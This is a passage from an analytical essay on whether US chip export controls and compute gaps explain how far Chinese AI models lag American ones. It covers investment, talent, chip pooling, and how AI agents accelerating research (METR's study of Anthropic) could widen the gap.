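GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute. Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months after Grok 4, used less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute and scored about two points lower, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either score. xAI had plenty of chips to train Grok 4, but didn't get a correspondingly better model.

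The lag also looks shorter because developers keep using leading chips for years. Models released in 2026 therefore partly reflect what companies could buy before the rules tightened. If the chip gap doubles in 2027, as Rhodium Group expects under strict enforcement, the effect on Chinese models may not be visible until 2028.

The formula still gives a rough estimate of how a change in the compute gap affects the lag. Each doubling of the gap adds ln 2 ÷ ln *g* years, which is about 7.6 months if methods improve threefold a year and about three months at the faster rates. If the controls have halved the compute Chinese developers would otherwise have had, they may account for about three of the seven or eight months of lag at those faster rates, but nobody knows whether they have halved it. The measured lags don't show this either, because Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the controls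 began.

### Money, talent and the number of developers

Chinese developers would probably have fewer chips even without the controls, because they have less money. Private investment in American AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Caixin Global. The website *US vs China* quotes Stanford's figure of $12.4 billion for China, about a 23rd as much. It adds that this figure leaves out much of the state's spending, and large companies such as Alibaba also pay for data centres out of their own profits. But lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, because Chinese buyers pay up to twice the manufacturer's price for smuggled chips, so some of them have money for chips they can't buy legally.

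French companies such as Mistral, unlike Chinese ones, can buy as many Nvidia chips as they can afford. In May 2025 Mistral released Medium 3, which scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek's updated R1, released the same month, scored 141.8. Being allowed to buy the chips was evidently not enough to put Mistral ahead of DeepSeek.

China's large pool of AI researchers probably shortens its lag. *Escape Velocity*, a report by the consultancy Futurum, estimates that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese or work in China's talent pipeline, and argues that the United States has no policy that could change this. But chip controls limit how many ideas these researchers can test.

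Chinese companies split the country's chips among them, which makes the shortage worse. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI spent even more. So a Chinese start-up may face a gap of 20 times or more when the national gap is six times. American companies also split their country's compute, but the leading developers each have enough for frontier-scale training.

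China's government could respond by concentrating its chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a national network, launched in 2022, that was meant to pool more than 300 exaflops of computing power by 2025. Measured in 16-bit operations, that is about 300,000 H100s, enough to train a model of GPT-6 Astra's size in a little over three months if they were all in one cluster. But the network's chips are spread across many sites, which makes a single training run difficult. To build one huge cluster, officials would have to take chips from competing companies, and that competition has produced several good developers instead of one.

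Since 2025, the lag does not appear to have simply followed the compute gap. The British institute's estimate of the lag for open models fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Over roughly the same period, the Council on Foreign Relations expected Huawei's compute output to fall from 5 to 4 per cent of Nvidia's, even on generous assumptions about its factories. Smuggling, renting and distillation all grew, and the first two may have kept China's total compute from falling as far behind.

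### When agents do the research

Compute may matter more once agents do much of the work of improving AI, because a company would then need chips to run the agents as well as their experiments.

The best evidence of how far this has gone comes from one company, Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

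Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. When METR included models from all companies, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. Anthropic may be ahead of the others in using AI for research, but METR also considered that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

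METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports. This might suggest that chips matter less than before. But training compute does not include the chips that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to give them more chips for experiments. If Anthropic did so, AI itself explains less than half of the speed-up. He uses a simple model of research:

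pace of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A Chinese developer with as many good researchers as its American rival but a sixth of the research compute would progress at 6^(−0.45), or about 45 per cent, of the American pace. If agents did all the research and each developer could run only as many as its chips allowed, the Chinese developer would also have a sixth of the labour, and its pace would drop to a sixth, or 17 per cent, of the American one. With a twelvefold compute gap, the pace would fall from 33 per cent to 8 per cent. China's large supply of engineers has so far partly made up for its lack of chips, but this advantage shrinks as agents replace engineers.

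The model exaggerates the effect in some ways. Ten times as many agents do not get ten times as much done, and human researchers still choose what to work on. Chinese developers also have capable agents of their own. According to scaling01, K3 was among the best models at writing the low-level code that makes AI experiments run faster on a given chip. Huawei's chips are also better suited to running agents than to training them, so China could run some of these agents on domestic chips.

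Even so, the amounts involved are large. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that for AI to have doubled Anthropic's overall rate of progress, it must have made the company's researchers roughly ten times as productive. The multiple is that high because better methods are only one source of progress, researchers' work is only one input to finding them, and each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Her estimate is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about 12 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a rough figure that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary customers do. A Chinese developer that copied Anthropic's best agent exactly would still need chips on that scale to get the same research out of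 it.

If American companies use their best agents internally for longer before releasing them, Chinese developers will have to wait longer to distil them. Public measures of the lag would not show this at first, because Epoch AI and CAISI mostly compare released models.
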